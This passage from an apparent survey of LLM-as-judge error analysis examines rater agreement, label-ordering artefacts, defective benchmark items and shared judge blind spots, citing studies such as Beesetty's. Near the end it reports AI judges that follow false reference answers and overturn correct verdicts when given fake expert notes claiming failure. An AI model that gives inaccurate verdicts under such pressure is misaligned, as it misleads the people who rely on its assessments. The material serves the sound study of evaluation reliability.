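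The samples are too small for even these cautious descriptions to mean much. With seven plans, changing one label moves the agreement by 14 percentage points. The expert used only two of the four reasons, choosing "wrong algorithm" for five plans and "suboptimal but correct algorithm" for two. A program that always answered "wrong algorithm" would also have matched the expert on five of seven, and one that always answered "major edits needed" would have matched three of the seven severity ratings. The comparison gives almost no evidence that the judge is good at naming reasons, though it can't show that the judge is bad at it either.

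The judge also checked whether each plan misunderstood the problem. The expert found a crucial false statement about the problem in just one plan, in which DeepSeek-R1 had invented an extra condition. The judge agreed with the expert on 20 of 22 plans (91%), but κ was −0.048. The high agreement is misleading, because these figures are possible only if the judge missed that plan and flagged exactly one other, in which the expert had found no such error.

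The judge's verdict on correctness is better supported, because the researchers could compare it with what the programs did. For all 19 models, plans that the judge called correct were more likely to lead to passing code. The correlation ranged from 0.39 to 0.79, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Plans that the judge called too slow also led to many more timeouts, which supports the "suboptimal" reasons more convincingly than the expert sample does. This comparison takes no extra work because the tests have to run anyway. It can't help with severity, since a program that needs one small fix fails the tests just like one that is hopeless.

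### One main label or several

When the list of labels is fixed, an answer can still have one label or several. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *KLEAR*, count one label per answer. They used GPT-5.4 to explain 5,808 wrong answers by three Korean models to multiple-choice exam questions. GPT-5.4 first wrote a worked solution with access to the reference answer. As the judge, it then read the model's reasoning alongside that solution and chose from 13 types of failure in three groups.

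| Group | Example | Share of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | The model recalls a fact incorrectly | 58.9% |
| Application | The model states the right rule but misjudges when it applies | 29.9% |
| Other | The answer is missing, or the question is defective | 11.2% |

The judge could give several types in order of importance, but the researchers counted only the first. The shares therefore add up to 100% and are easy to read, but they don't show when a model got a fact wrong and then also misapplied a rule. This affects the 867 answers that were given more than one type; the other 4,941 were given only one. If the researchers had counted every type, the share of answers with an application failure could have been anywhere from 29.9% to 44.8%.

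Kim and colleagues also tested whether the labels identify real causes by giving two of the models the missing knowledge and asking again. The models corrected 91% and 85% of the answers labelled as incorrect recall, as expected if that label is accurate. But they also corrected 76% and 79% of the answers labelled as knowing the rule but misjudging its scope. The models might have corrected some of these on any second attempt, and stating a rule clearly can also help a model apply it. Even so, the two labels differ much less than their names suggest.

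The scheme has a type for defective questions, such as those with a wrong reference answer or two identical options, and the judge used it for 342 answers. Without it, the judge would have had to attribute those failures to the model. If the judge had put all 342 in the knowledge group, that group's share would have risen from 58.9% to 64.8%.

*COCOABENCH* (2026) dealt with defects earlier. Its 153 tasks require an agent to combine web search, programming and reading images. Before the main test, the developers ran several agents, read the logs to separate the agents' failures from faults in the tasks, and removed tasks that stayed ambiguous. This keeps known defects out of the error percentages, but a defect nobody noticed in the pilot will later look like an agent failure.

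The best agent solved 45.1% of these tasks. The failure analysis uses three broad groups: reasoning and planning, tool use, and visual grounding (connecting what is in an image to the task). One failed run can easily belong to all three. For example, an agent shopping online might misread a product photo, click the wrong button and forget part of the request. With only one label per run, the count would miss two of these problems.

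Allowing several labels solves this, but the percentages then depend heavily on how sure the judge has to be before assigning each one. The invented figures below describe the same 100 failed runs under three different instructions.

| Instruction to the judge | Planning | Tool use | Vision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give the main cause only | 45% | 35% | 20% |
| Give every cause that is clearly present | 60% | 50% | 25% |
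| Give every cause, including doubtful ones | 85% | 60% | 50% |

Vision problems go from a fifth of the failures to half of them, although the agents have not changed. Telling the judge to include doubtful labels makes sense if people will review the cases, because they can dismiss a false alarm more easily than they can find a missed problem. But it inflates the counts, which makes them a poor basis for claiming that half of all failures involve vision. The inflation is greatest for whichever problem is hardest to rule out from a log.

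The damage is worse if the judge gives only labels and no explanation, because nobody can find and remove the doubtful ones. The judge in *LinAlg-Bench* has to record the step, a description of the error and its confidence, so a reader who distrusts the 270 sign errors can check them and recount.

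## The Compositional Collapse study: raters agree that an answer is wrong but not why

A fixed list of labels lets researchers calculate κ, but they still have to decide which label to count when two fit, and how to describe each label to the judge. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, shows how much can depend on these decisions. The project began as a study of failures, and one kind of mistake seemed to be the most common in all twelve models. But this result depended mainly on the order in which a program tested the categories. When native speakers read a sample of the answers, they saw the mistake in only 38 of the 94 cases where the judge had reported it.

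### The category and the judge

Beesetty uses the term Compositional Collapse for a mistake in which the model identifies something the problem requires and then drops or misuses it. For example, it might state that a rate changes partway through a journey and then use the old rate for the whole distance. Missing the change entirely, or identifying it and then making an arithmetic error, would not count.

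The data are school-level word problems from mGSM-Symbolic, a machine-translated benchmark. The 22 problems have only eight different structures, because most repeat another problem with new numbers. Each problem appears in nine of the eleven languages. Twelve models, from small open ones to Claude Sonnet 5, produced 2,316 usable records, of which 1,546 were wrong. Accuracy ranged from 0.5% for Neural-Chat-7b to 70% for Claude Haiku 4.5.

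Claude Sonnet 5 also judged every record. It received the question, the reference answer and the model's output, and decided whether the final answer was correct. It then looked for evidence of three kinds of failure, and for each one it had to quote the output or write "none".

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Compositional Collapse | The model notices or invents a required part, then drops it or misapplies it as a whole |
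| Reasoning Drift | The early steps are correct, but a later step brings in an error that spreads |
| Format Instability | The output breaks a required structure (relevant to one set of problems only) |
| Mismodeling | The judge found no evidence for any of the others |

The judge could report several failures for the same answer. A simple program then reduced these to one label by checking the categories in a fixed order and stopping at the first match. Putting Compositional Collapse first did not seem important at the time.

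### How the order of the tests picked the winner

In the pencil question, suppose that the model that answered 354 had first written "The school gives away 6 full boxes." Its response would mention the boxes but then subtract 6 pencils, which fits Compositional Collapse. It would also calculate 24 × 15 = 360 correctly before going wrong in a later step, which fits Reasoning Drift. The program would report only the label it tested first.

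Of the 1,546 wrong answers, 775 (50.1%) had evidence for more than one category, and 761 of those had evidence for exactly two, Collapse and Drift. This overlap is unsurprising, because an answer in which the model identifies a part early and drops it later will usually look like a good start followed by a bad step.

The published figures allow a rough breakdown of the failures, which shows why the order had such a large effect.

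| Evidence that the judge reported | Share of failures | Label if Collapse comes first | Label if Drift comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapse only | 26.4% | Collapse | Collapse |
| Collapse and Drift | 49.2% | Collapse | Drift |
| Drift only | 14.9% | Drift | Drift |
| None | 8.5% | Mismodeling | Mismodeling |

The remaining 1% involves format problems. The program assigns the block in the second row to whichever category it tests first. The four categories have 24 possible orders, but only six give different results because Mismodeling covers only failures that fit none of the other categories. Across those six, Collapse's share of failures ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% and Drift's from 14.9% to 64.7%. Collapse was the most common category in three orders and Drift in the other three.

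Testing Drift before Collapse changed the most common category in eleven of the twelve models. The exception was Claude Sonnet 5, which was also the judge. Only 10.9% of its failures had evidence for more than one category, compared with 30.5% to 72.3% for the other models. Its mistakes may be easier to classify, or it may settle doubtful cases into a single category more readily when it judges its own answers. The study can't distinguish between these explanations.

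Very weak models account for part of the overlap. Four of the twelve models got less than 10% of the problems right and contributed almost half of the failures. Among the other eight, 38.7% of failures still had evidence for more than one category.

Beesetty withdrew the claim that Collapse was the most common failure and reported the share of each model's failures with any evidence of Collapse, which ranged from 50.0% to 90.2%. This share doesn't depend on the order, but its accuracy still depends on the quality of the judge's evidence.

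Every system that reports one label per answer has some rule for choosing when several fit. ErrorMap takes the first major error, and Kim and colleagues had their judge rank the types of failure and counted only the top one. These rules are easier to defend than a fixed order of categories because they are based on something in the answer. But if a judge records only one label, there is no record of the others that would have fit. Beesetty could later test all six orders only because the judge had filled in a separate field for each category.

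### Agreement on the answer and on the reason

To check the judge's evidence, Beesetty gave 179 of the transcripts to native speakers, one for each language. They saw the question, the reference answer and the model's output, but not the judge's verdict or the category name. They first decided whether the final answer was correct. If it wasn't, they decided whether the model had identified a key detail and then dropped or misused it. The instructions defined this failure in plain language and gave one invented example.

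The readers and the judge agreed on correctness in 97.8% of cases (κ = 0.932). All four disagreements came from text that had been cut off. In two of them, the reader's copy ended before the final answer.

The readers judged 142 answers wrong and went on to the second question for each of them.

| | Judge: Collapse | Judge: not Collapse | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reader: Collapse | 38 | 14 | 52 |
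| Reader: not Collapse | 56 | 34 | 90 |
| Total | 94 | 48 | 142 |

They agreed on 38 + 34 = 72 answers, so p_o = 72/142 = 0.507. Chance agreement is

p_e = (94 × 52 + 48 × 90) / 142² = 0.457

and κ = (0.507 − 0.457) / (1 − 0.457), or about 0.093.

κ can be misleadingly low when one label dominates, but here the raw agreement is also poor. The judge and the readers agreed on about half of the answers in a yes-or-no task. PABAK, which adjusts κ for this imbalance, is even lower, at 0.014.

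The contrast with 0.932 is the study's main finding. It rules out simple explanations such as illegible transcripts, careless readers or a judge that couldn't understand the languages. The judge and the readers could all compare an answer with the reference, but they disagreed about whether the model had "noticed" a detail and then dropped it, which takes interpretation to decide.

### A second reader and a second prompt

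A κ near zero could mean that the category is too vague for anyone to apply consistently, or that people apply it consistently and the judge doesn't. To find out which, Beesetty had a second native speaker of each language read the same 142 answers with the same definition and example. The second readers marked 21 answers as unclear, which left 121 for comparison.

The human readers agreed fairly well (κ = 0.659, uncertainty interval 0.51 to 0.79), and the two groups reported the mistake at similar rates. Counting every unclear answer as "no" barely changes the result, while counting every one as "yes" lowers κ to 0.467, still well above the judge's agreement with either group. The category was therefore usable, and the problem had to be in the judge or its instructions.

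The next test ran Claude Sonnet 5 again on the same 142 answers, this time with the readers' instructions copied word for word.

| Comparison | Answers | Raw agreement | κ |
|---|---|---|---|
| First and second readers | 121 | 83.5% | 0.659 |
| Original judge and first readers | 121 | 50.4% | 0.074 |
| Original judge and second readers | 121 | 52.1% | 0.094 |
| Judge with the readers' instructions and first readers | 106 | 77.4% | 0.537 |
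| Judge with the readers' instructions and second readers | 106 | 82.1% | 0.636 |
| The same judge under the two prompts | 106 | 58.5% | 0.197 |

With the readers' instructions, the judge agreed with the readers almost as well as they agreed with each other. It also stopped reporting the mistake too often, with a rate of 44.3%, close to the readers' 40.5% and 42.1%. The same model's judgments under the two prompts agreed only slightly better than chance, so a κ for "Claude Sonnet 5 as a judge" would mean little without the prompt used.

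The comparison slightly favors the new prompt, which also let the judge answer "unclear". The judge did so for 15 of the 121 answers, leaving 106 to compare. Those 15 were presumably among the harder ones, and people might also agree with each other more without them. Leaving them out doesn't explain the improvement, though, because the original prompt reached a κ of only 0.147 with the second readers on the same 106 answers.

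Beesetty lists four differences between the original prompt and the readers' instructions.

| | Original prompt | Readers' instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | The model "noticed or invented" the part | The model noticed it |
| Task | Look for evidence of every failure in every transcript | Answer one yes-or-no question about a wrong answer |
| Example | None | A quantity that a model calculates and then leaves out of the last step |
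| Reference answer | Judge the output against it | Available, without this instruction |

The rerun changed all four at once, so we can't tell which of them mattered. The request to look for every failure is a plausible cause, because a judge given an empty evidence field may tend to fill it. The definition could matter just as much. A mistake that includes invented details is a broader category, and the original judge may have applied its own definition correctly. In that case, 66% and 37% measure different things. Changing one difference at a time would take only four more runs of 142 calls each.

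Both groups of readers and the second version of the judge were given the same clear example of a forgotten quantity, and they may have looked only for that pattern. The κ of 0.659 shows that people can apply the category consistently with this definition and this example. Agreement might be lower with a different example or none.

### A clause that went missing in translation

Agreement figures don't show the direction of a disagreement. The judge reported Collapse in 66.2% of the 142 answers, 1.81 times the first readers' rate of 36.6%. Nearly all of this gap came from Telugu, Swahili and Bengali. Telugu and Bengali appeared in only one set of problems, which contained just two problems with the same structure, so Beesetty read those two closely.

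These problems ask what percentage of some puppies have spots. In the English version of one, each of Ibrahim's dogs has "13 puppies with spots", so all 702 of his puppies count as spotted and the reference answer is 801 out of 900, or 89%. The Bengali and Chinese translations mention the 13 puppies but leave out the spots. The correct answer to the translated question is therefore 99 out of 900, or 11%, which is what the models answered in Bengali. None of the twelve models was marked right on any of these problems in Bengali or Chinese.

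The judge reported Collapse in 27 of the 32 wrong answers to these two translations. This follows from its instructions, because when the reference answer is 89%, a solution that mentions Ibrahim's puppies but leaves them out of the spotted group looks as if the model noticed a required part and dropped it. The first readers saw the mistake in 4 of the 32 answers and the second readers in 8. One reader, who didn't know about the defect, explained that the model had counted no spotted puppies for Ibrahim "because spots were not mentioned".

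Beesetty also had an automatic check that compares the numbers in all translations of a problem. It had found other faults, such as a Chinese version that says every apartment is vacant, where the original has eight vacant apartments in each of five complexes. This changes the answer from 40 to 500. But the check couldn't find the missing spots, because the translations kept every number in the puppy problems.

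The paper gives enough data to work out how much of the disagreement the defect explains. It reports the rates and κ for the puppy problems and for all the others, and only one set of whole numbers fits them.

| Problems | Both report Collapse | Neither does | Judge only | Reader only | κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puppy problems, all languages | 11 | 11 | 35 | 0 | 0.108 |
| All other problems | 27 | 23 | 21 | 14 | 0.180 |
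| Total | 38 | 34 | 56 | 14 | 0.093 |

Outside the puppy problems, the judge reported Collapse only 1.17 times as often as the readers, so most of the apparent bias disappears. But the judge and the readers still disagreed on 35 of 85 answers. Two sets of labels can therefore give similar error percentages even when they differ on many individual answers.

The 1.17 ratio leaves out all the puppy problems, including those with intact translations. Removing only the 32 answers to the Bengali and Chinese versions would lower the ratio from 1.81 to about 1.40. The rest of the drop comes mainly from the Telugu version, where the translation was fine but the judge still reported the mistake far more often than the reader did. Beesetty, the study's author, was the Telugu reader in the first round, so this part of the gap depends on the author's own judgment.

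### Four checks, and the limits of the study

Beesetty recommends four checks before anyone compares failure rates across models:

1. Change the order of the tests. If a program picks one label from several, run it again with other orders. This needs no new calls to the judge.
2. Report how often categories occur together. If half of the failures fit two labels, a chart with one label per failure can't mean very much.
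3. Get human labels, and cover the hard cases. When readers for only six languages had replied, κ was 0.280 and the judge's rate almost matched theirs (62.1% and 58.6%). The languages that came back first were the ones in which the models did best.
4. If the judge reports a failure more often than people do, find the answers responsible before calling the difference a bias of the judge.

The paper also urges a second round of human review, and the study's results strongly support this. With only one reader per language, a κ of 0.093 would naturally have suggested that the category was unworkable.

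The evidence is narrow. One author defined the category, wrote the original prompt, and read the answers in one of the languages. The problems have eight structures, all at school level, and the human comparison covers a single category. Each language had one reader per round, so a strict reader and an unusual language would look the same in the data. Beesetty suggests that reported failure percentages can come from the measuring procedure for other lists of categories too, but presents this as a hypothesis. The sample was also too small to test whether the judge's mistakes would change the ranking of the models. A judge that is wrong about many individual answers could still rank models correctly if its mistakes were spread evenly across them.

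Claims about the effect of the order need less caution because the effect follows from simple counting. It will appear wherever many failures fit more than one label and a fixed rule picks one of them.

### Other measurements from 2026

Several other studies from 2026 compared error labels assigned by different people, or by people and judges. They differ in subject and number of labels, and some include correct answers, so the figures below are only a rough guide to what is normal.

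*CulturalRiddles* (Nguyen, Hu and colleagues, 2026) collects riddles that native speakers wrote about their own cultures. Annotators sorted the models' answers into 13 types, including some for correct answers. When two people labelled the same 4,018 answers, their κ was 0.80 for whether an answer was correct but only 0.31 for its type, or 0.41 with partial credit for similar types. Agreement between these two people dropped in the same way as Beesetty found between the judge and readers.

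One riddle asks for the name of the "German 9/11". The answer is Schicksalstag, the "day of fate" on 9 November. One model answered "11 September 2001", which was labelled "right category, wrong entity". Another answered "the attack of 11 September 2001", which was labelled "other", with a note that the model had misread the date. Either label would suit both answers. A third model named the Reichstag fire of 1933. The fire did happen, but the answer was labelled "hallucinated" because the definition also covers irrelevant answers. Nguyen and colleagues treat the error types as descriptive only, which seems right. The most common type was "hallucinated", at 24% of the responses that people or fixed rules had scored, while "right category, wrong entity" made up 16%. Choosing between these two labels was one of the main sources of disagreement among annotators.

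The two annotators in *AlphaDiana* agreed on 86.8% of individual decisions, with a κ of 0.47. Chance agreement was about 75%, because most of the 17 codes don't apply to most traces. The judge agreed with one annotator on 91.5% of decisions and with the other on 84.5%, an average of 88.0%. Using only one of these annotators would have led to a noticeably different conclusion about the judge.

Among these studies, *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (Oladri, Varadaraju Priya and Wu, 2026) reports the highest agreement between people. It studies quantization, which stores a model's weights with fewer bits to save memory. Two people sorted 300 outputs into six categories with a κ of 0.906. They always agreed on the four categories for wrong answers, and disagreed only about whether a correct answer had shown enough of its reasoning.

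The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, was much less stable. A second, independent judging pass over 600 outputs gave the same category in 71.3% of cases, but half of the sample was correct answers, which are easier to sort. The published counts imply that the two passes agreed on only about 55% of the wrong answers. Agreement also varied widely by category. It was 80.6% for "Shortcut Collapse", in which a model skips required steps, and 0% for the 36 cases of "Confidence Snowballing", in which one early error spreads through otherwise sound reasoning.

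That zero affects one of the main results. Oladri and colleagues report that strong quantization changed how one small model failed. Shortcuts rose from 44% to 78% of its wrong answers, while snowballing fell from 15.8% to almost nothing. They mark snowballing as a category with weaker evidence, but that caveat is too mild because a second pass never confirmed the label. The rise in shortcuts is better supported, though some of it could come from the judge moving doubtful cases from snowballing to shortcuts.

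Katzy, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Non-English Developer Support in Machine Learning for Software Engineering*, studied code comments written by models. People read 12,500 comments in five languages and derived 26 types of error from them. LLM judges agreed with these human labels better than any other automatic method, but they were too critical and unstable across languages. They also did not reliably detect errors of language and meaning. Language errors were up to 15 times as frequent outside English, so the judges were weak on the kind of error that distinguished the other languages from English.

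| Study | Labels | Human labels | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beesetty | 1 category, yes or no | κ 0.659 between readers | κ 0.07–0.09 with readers; 0.54–0.64 with their instructions |
| Nguyen and colleagues | 13 types | κ 0.31, or 0.41 with partial credit | κ 0.38–0.52 |
| *AlphaDiana* | 17 codes, several allowed | κ 0.472 | κ 0.538 |
| Oladri and colleagues | 6 categories | κ 0.906 | Two passes agree on 71.3% |
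| Katzy and colleagues | 26 types | 12,500 comments labelled by hand | Best automatic method, but unreliable on language and meaning |

In the top three rows, a judge given roughly the same guidance as the human raters agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. This supports Beesetty's conclusion that the instructions can matter more than the model. It also limits what a better model could achieve. If two people using the same guide reach a κ of 0.4, a judge can't agree with either of them much more than that until somebody rewrites the guide.

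### Judges that make the same mistakes

Human labels are expensive, so researchers often compare a judge with a second model instead. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. Suppose two judges each answer yes-or-no questions correctly 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, they agree on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions. If they always get the same questions wrong, they agree on 100%, even though 30% of their answers are wrong.

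In Beesetty's data, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which used the original prompt, had a κ of 0.333 with the original judge but only 0.064 and 0.090 with the two groups of readers. A researcher without human readers would have seen fair agreement between two strong models from different companies and might have accepted the labels. The shared prompt probably explains much of that agreement. It can't explain all of it, because the older Qwen2.5-32b used the same prompt and agreed with none of the other raters. It reported the mistake in only 13% of the answers.

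Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) ran a much larger test in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*. They compared three LLM judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek with two decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text. All five assessed the same 5,003 pairs of a text and a criterion, from seven benchmarks with human labels. The task was to give scores and verdicts on criteria, such as the quality of an essay's grammar, rather than to label errors, but it resembles what a judge does when it fills in ErrorMap's form.

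On all seven sets of texts with graded scores, the judges agreed with each other more than with people. On answers from chat assistants, for example, the average quadratic weighted kappa was 0.66 between judges and 0.31 between judges and human labels. The gap was smallest on a set of chatbot replies, where the corresponding averages were 0.61 and 0.50.

Rao and Callison-Burch then took the 12 errors from each of the seven sets about which Jev, one of the decision models, had been most confident, 84 in total. The three LLM judges gave 252 verdicts on these cases, and 242 of them (96.0%) repeated Jev's wrong answer. To find out how many repeats to expect without shared errors, they counted how often each LLM judge gave the same wrong answer on other texts with the same criterion and human label. The expected rate was therefore 50.3%. More expensive models from the same three companies still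 repeated 94.8% of the errors. For the other decision model, Perplexity's Decider, the three original LLM judges repeated 86.5% of the errors, compared with an expected 47.9%.

The official label may not always be the only reasonable one, because the human raters were not unanimous on most of the items that Jev confidently got wrong. The raters may also have followed conventions that were missing from the judges' instructions. On essays by language learners, people gave one of the two highest grades in 36% of cases, while Jev and the three LLM judges each did so in less than 5%. This pattern would appear if all four misunderstood what a top grade means. Rao and Callison-Burch offer this explanation tentatively, and it resembles what Beesetty found when the judge and the readers worked from different instructions.

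Taking the median verdict of several judges was never clearly more accurate than using the best single judge. A meta-judge, such as the one that accepted about 91% of ErrorMap's analyses, may not help either, because it will accept the judge's mistakes if it shares the judge's blind spots.

Disagreement between judges is more useful than agreement because it identifies answers that a person should read. Nguyen and colleagues had two LLM judges mark riddle answers as right or wrong. Where the judges disagreed, two people also disagreed in 27% of cases, compared with about 3% where the judges agreed. But the judges shared about two thirds of their errors, and checking only their disagreements would miss those. Among answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model in the test, both judges accepted 9.0% of those that people had rejected. Each judge also rejected at least a quarter of the correct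 answers that differed from the reference.

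## Answers wrongly marked wrong: what a judge does when there is no error to find

In one question from GSM8K, a school mathematics benchmark, four girls raise $750, $430, $700 and $300 for a carnival, which makes $2,180 in total. The reference solution adds $400 instead of $300 for the last girl and gets $2,280, so the benchmark marks the correct answer wrong. An error-analysis judge would then be told that a correct answer is wrong and asked to name its first major error.

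Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, list this question among many with defects. They distinguish wrong reference answers, ambiguous questions and grading faults, in which the scoring program rejects a correct answer because of its form. Grading faults take the most work to find, because a reviewer has to read the models' outputs as well as the question.

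### Finding suspect questions

Truong and colleagues start with a table of results that has a row for each model and a column for each question. They assume that a model's average score sums up its ability. From this they derive the Rasch model, a standard formula in educational testing:

P(correct) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − z))

Here θ is the model's ability and z is the question's difficulty. Under this formula, a stronger model is more likely to answer each question correctly, so results on two questions should never be negatively correlated. If strong models fail a question that weak ones pass, its correlations with the other questions can turn negative, which makes the question suspect.

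Researchers ranked the questions in each of nine benchmarks by their average correlation with the other questions, and experts read the 50 most suspicious in each. On the benchmark where the method worked best, 42 of the 50 (84%) had flaws. One GSM8K question asks for the total price of some popsicles and ice cream bars, which is $7. The scoring program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00", so it marked models wrong when they copied the question's notation.

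The method needs results from many models. Truong and colleagues recommend 60 to 80, from at least ten organisations. It can also flag a sound question that tests an unusual skill. It can't flag a question that every model fails, because scores that are all zero can't correlate with anything. It would therefore have missed the Bengali word problems with the missing clause, which none of Beesetty's twelve models passed.

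A judge model can examine such questions. Truong and colleagues gave OpenAI's o1 the question, the reference answer and several graded responses. They prompted it to solve the question itself, compare its result with the reference, look for ambiguity, and then check whether the scoring program had rejected any good responses. If o1 judged a question invalid, it had to name the type of defect and justify it in at most 15 words.

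They tried this on the first 100 questions of GSM8K. Human reviewers found about 30 of them invalid, and the published percentages imply that one was ambiguous, one had a wrong reference answer and 28 were graded incorrectly. The paper reports that o1 identified invalid questions with 98% precision, which would mean 98% of its flags were right. But with only 30 invalid questions, a single false flag would lower precision to 97%, so the figure may be the share of all 100 questions that o1 classified correctly. On either reading, o1 made very few mistakes.

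Most of the 30% comes from one scoring program that extracts the last number in a response and compares it character by character, so it isn't a general defect rate. It also isn't the share of correct answers rejected, since only the models that wrote "$7.00" failed the popsicle question.

### Defects in current benchmarks

Newer and harder benchmarks have defects too. FrontierMath is a set of very difficult mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI, written and vetted by expert mathematicians. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A month later, after human review, *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* (2026) put the share with errors at 42%. The changelog in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) lists 135 problems corrected and 12 removed, out of what must have been 350.

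Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* describes an earlier correction to one of the public sample problems, which contained a mistake in its wording. Several models had correctly solved the problem as printed, but their answers didn't match the reference.

*Before They Can Solve* (2026) reports a similar rate for multiple-choice questions about software engineering. Its audit classified 727 of 1,682 questions (43.2%) from the benchmark APTBench as invalid because the designated answer was wrong or wasn't the only correct one. For one question, the answer key listed option A as correct but not option C, although the two were identical. The audit was largely automated, so the exact rate is less certain than for FrontierMath.

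### How defects distort the labels

A small share of defective questions can make up a large share of a strong model's failures. Suppose that a model fails 50 of 1,000 questions (5%), and that on 20 questions (2% of the total) it gave a good answer that the benchmark rejected. Then

share of failures that are not the model's own = 0.02 / 0.05 = 40%

If benchmark defects cause 20 of a model's 50 failures, a judge that always finds an error will write 20 labels describing mistakes that the model never made. For a weaker model that fails 200 questions, the same 20 defects account for at most 10% of failures, and probably less, because the model would have got some of the affected questions wrong anyway.

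This can make two models look different when they aren't. In the invented figures below, half of each model's real errors are in reasoning and half are in calculation, and the judge labels every wrongly rejected answer a reasoning error.

| | Older model | Newer model |
|---|---|---|
| Failures | 200 | 50 |
| Good answers rejected by the benchmark | 20 | 20 |
| Real reasoning errors | 90 | 15 |
| Real calculation errors | 90 | 15 |
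| Answers labelled "reasoning error" | 110 (55%) | 35 (70%) |

The model has improved equally at both, and the defects have not changed, but a developer who saw only the last row would conclude that reasoning has become the main obstacle. This distortion grows as models get better, which is also when people most want to know what the remaining failures are.

Marking correct answers wrong also distorts accuracy scores. Truong and colleagues point out that DeepSeek-R1 ranked third from the bottom on GSM8K before the benchmark was revised and second from the top afterwards. An error analysis of the original results would presumably have attributed errors to many correct answers.

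### Judges with a false reference answer

The most direct evidence on how judges treat a correct answer that the benchmark marks wrong comes from Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026). In *Judging Against the Reference*, they replaced the reference answers to factual questions with false ones and asked 13 judges to grade by those references. A judge that followed the instruction would accept a false answer that matched the reference and reject the true one.

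Between 95% and 99.7% of GPT-5's verdicts agreed with the false reference. On science questions with randomly chosen false references, its agreement averaged 95.3% across true answers and false answers that matched the reference. It must therefore have rejected the true answer at least 90.6% of the time, even if it accepted every matching false answer. Llama 3.3 70B averaged only 36.2% on the same test, so it accepted the true answer at least 27.6% of the time, against its instructions.

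Lee and colleagues treat such departures from the reference answer as a failure. They are right about grading, because a benchmark score means little if the judge substitutes its own reference answers. But in error analysis, a judge that follows a wrong reference answer will look for a fault in a correct response. The judges in the test gave only verdicts, so the results don't show what explanation GPT-5 would have given.

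In *Benchmarks Saturate When the Model Gets Smarter Than the Judge*, Ballon, Algaba and colleagues (2026) found the same behaviour with real defects. They revised Omni-MATH, the set of competition problems that supplied ErrorMap's cubes example, and edited 14.6% of its 4,428 problem statements. One problem asks for all pairs of positive whole numbers m and n for which mn − 1 divides m² + n². The reference lists only four pairs, with no number larger than 3. GPT-5 answered that the solutions are all pairs with m² + n² = 5(mn − 1), which is correct and includes pairs missing from the reference, such as (9, 2), where 85 = 5 × 17. The judge, GPT-5 mini, had instructions to treat the reference as correct, so it marked this answer wrong. An error-analysis judge with the same reference could easily have written "includes extra solutions".

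Other problems were missing their images. One asks for the perimeter of "the figure shown" without including a figure. On 28 problems of this kind, GPT-5 replied that it lacked the necessary information, and the researchers confirmed this. GPT-5 mini marked all 28 replies wrong, and Omni-Judge, the benchmark's own grading model, marked 27 wrong. Neither had been asked to check the question, and ErrorMap's prompt doesn't include that instruction either.

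Omni-Judge also marked correct answers wrong on sound problems. Ballon and colleagues had two mathematicians examine 100 GPT-5 answers on which the two judges disagreed. Fourteen involved a defect in the dataset. Among the rest, Omni-Judge was wrong 96.4% of the time, usually because it misjudged whether two expressions were equal. In one case, it rejected n(n + 1)/3, rounded up, because the reference gave the same quantity as a sum. The sample contains only disagreements, so neither figure is an error rate for the whole benchmark.

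References can also be true but incomplete. *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* examined 26 answers that were marked wrong against the references but that human annotators found factually correct. Judges given only the references scored these answers about 0.3 out of 1 on average, while judges given retrieved facts instead scored them 0.65 to 0.78. In a larger set of 624 answers, judging by the reference wrongly accepted 5 and wrongly rejected 66. A match with the reference is therefore good evidence that an answer is right, but a mismatch is much weaker evidence that it is wrong.

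### Does asking for an explanation create errors?

A request to explain and repair an answer implies that the answer is wrong, even without a false reference. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) reports that models often reject correct programs and that more elaborate prompts can make this worse. If the effect were large, it would be a serious problem for error analysis, which consists almost entirely of asking for explanations and repairs.

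A replication, *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Sabry, 2026), found a much smaller effect. It also found that the original study's released code never ran the tests in one of its benchmarks, so programs could count as correct without passing them, and some of the judges' "false" rejections may have been right. When asked to explain and fix programs, judges in the replication rejected 20.3% of those that the original scoring marked correct, compared with an average of 60.7% in the original results. With labels that reviewers had checked, they rejected 5.9% of correct programs, compared with 3.7% when they gave only a verdict.

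So asking for an explanation does seem to produce some imaginary errors, but only about two more per hundred correct programs. Defective labels had made the judges look far worse than they were. These judges could still accept the program, though, whereas a judge that has already been told the answer is wrong is under more pressure to find an error.

### A false report of failure

Brown and colleagues measured that pressure by giving the judge notes from a supposed domain expert that always contradicted its own verdict on an AI agent's work. Each verdict was the majority of three assessments, and automatic tests showed which verdicts were right. The table shows how many initially correct verdicts the notes overturned.

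| Judge | Correct verdicts overturned | By false reports of failure | By false reports of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 287 of 747 (38%) | 43% | 25% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 196 of 691 (28%) | 36% | 13% |
| Qwen3-235B | 169 of 707 (24%) | 23% | 28% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78 of 731 (11%) | 10% | 12% |

The paper's headline figure of 40% matches the average for Opus 4.7 when each of the five datasets counts equally. The results for gpt-oss-120b matter most here because ErrorMap uses the same model. It was nearly three times as vulnerable to a false report of failure as to a false report of success, and ErrorMap's prompt always reports a failure. The share of its correct verdicts that were overturned ranged from 6% on web research to 48% on database tasks, although the database figure is based on only 46 verdicts. Sonnet 4.6 may be more vulnerable to false reports than its results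 suggest, because it had produced the work in two of the datasets.

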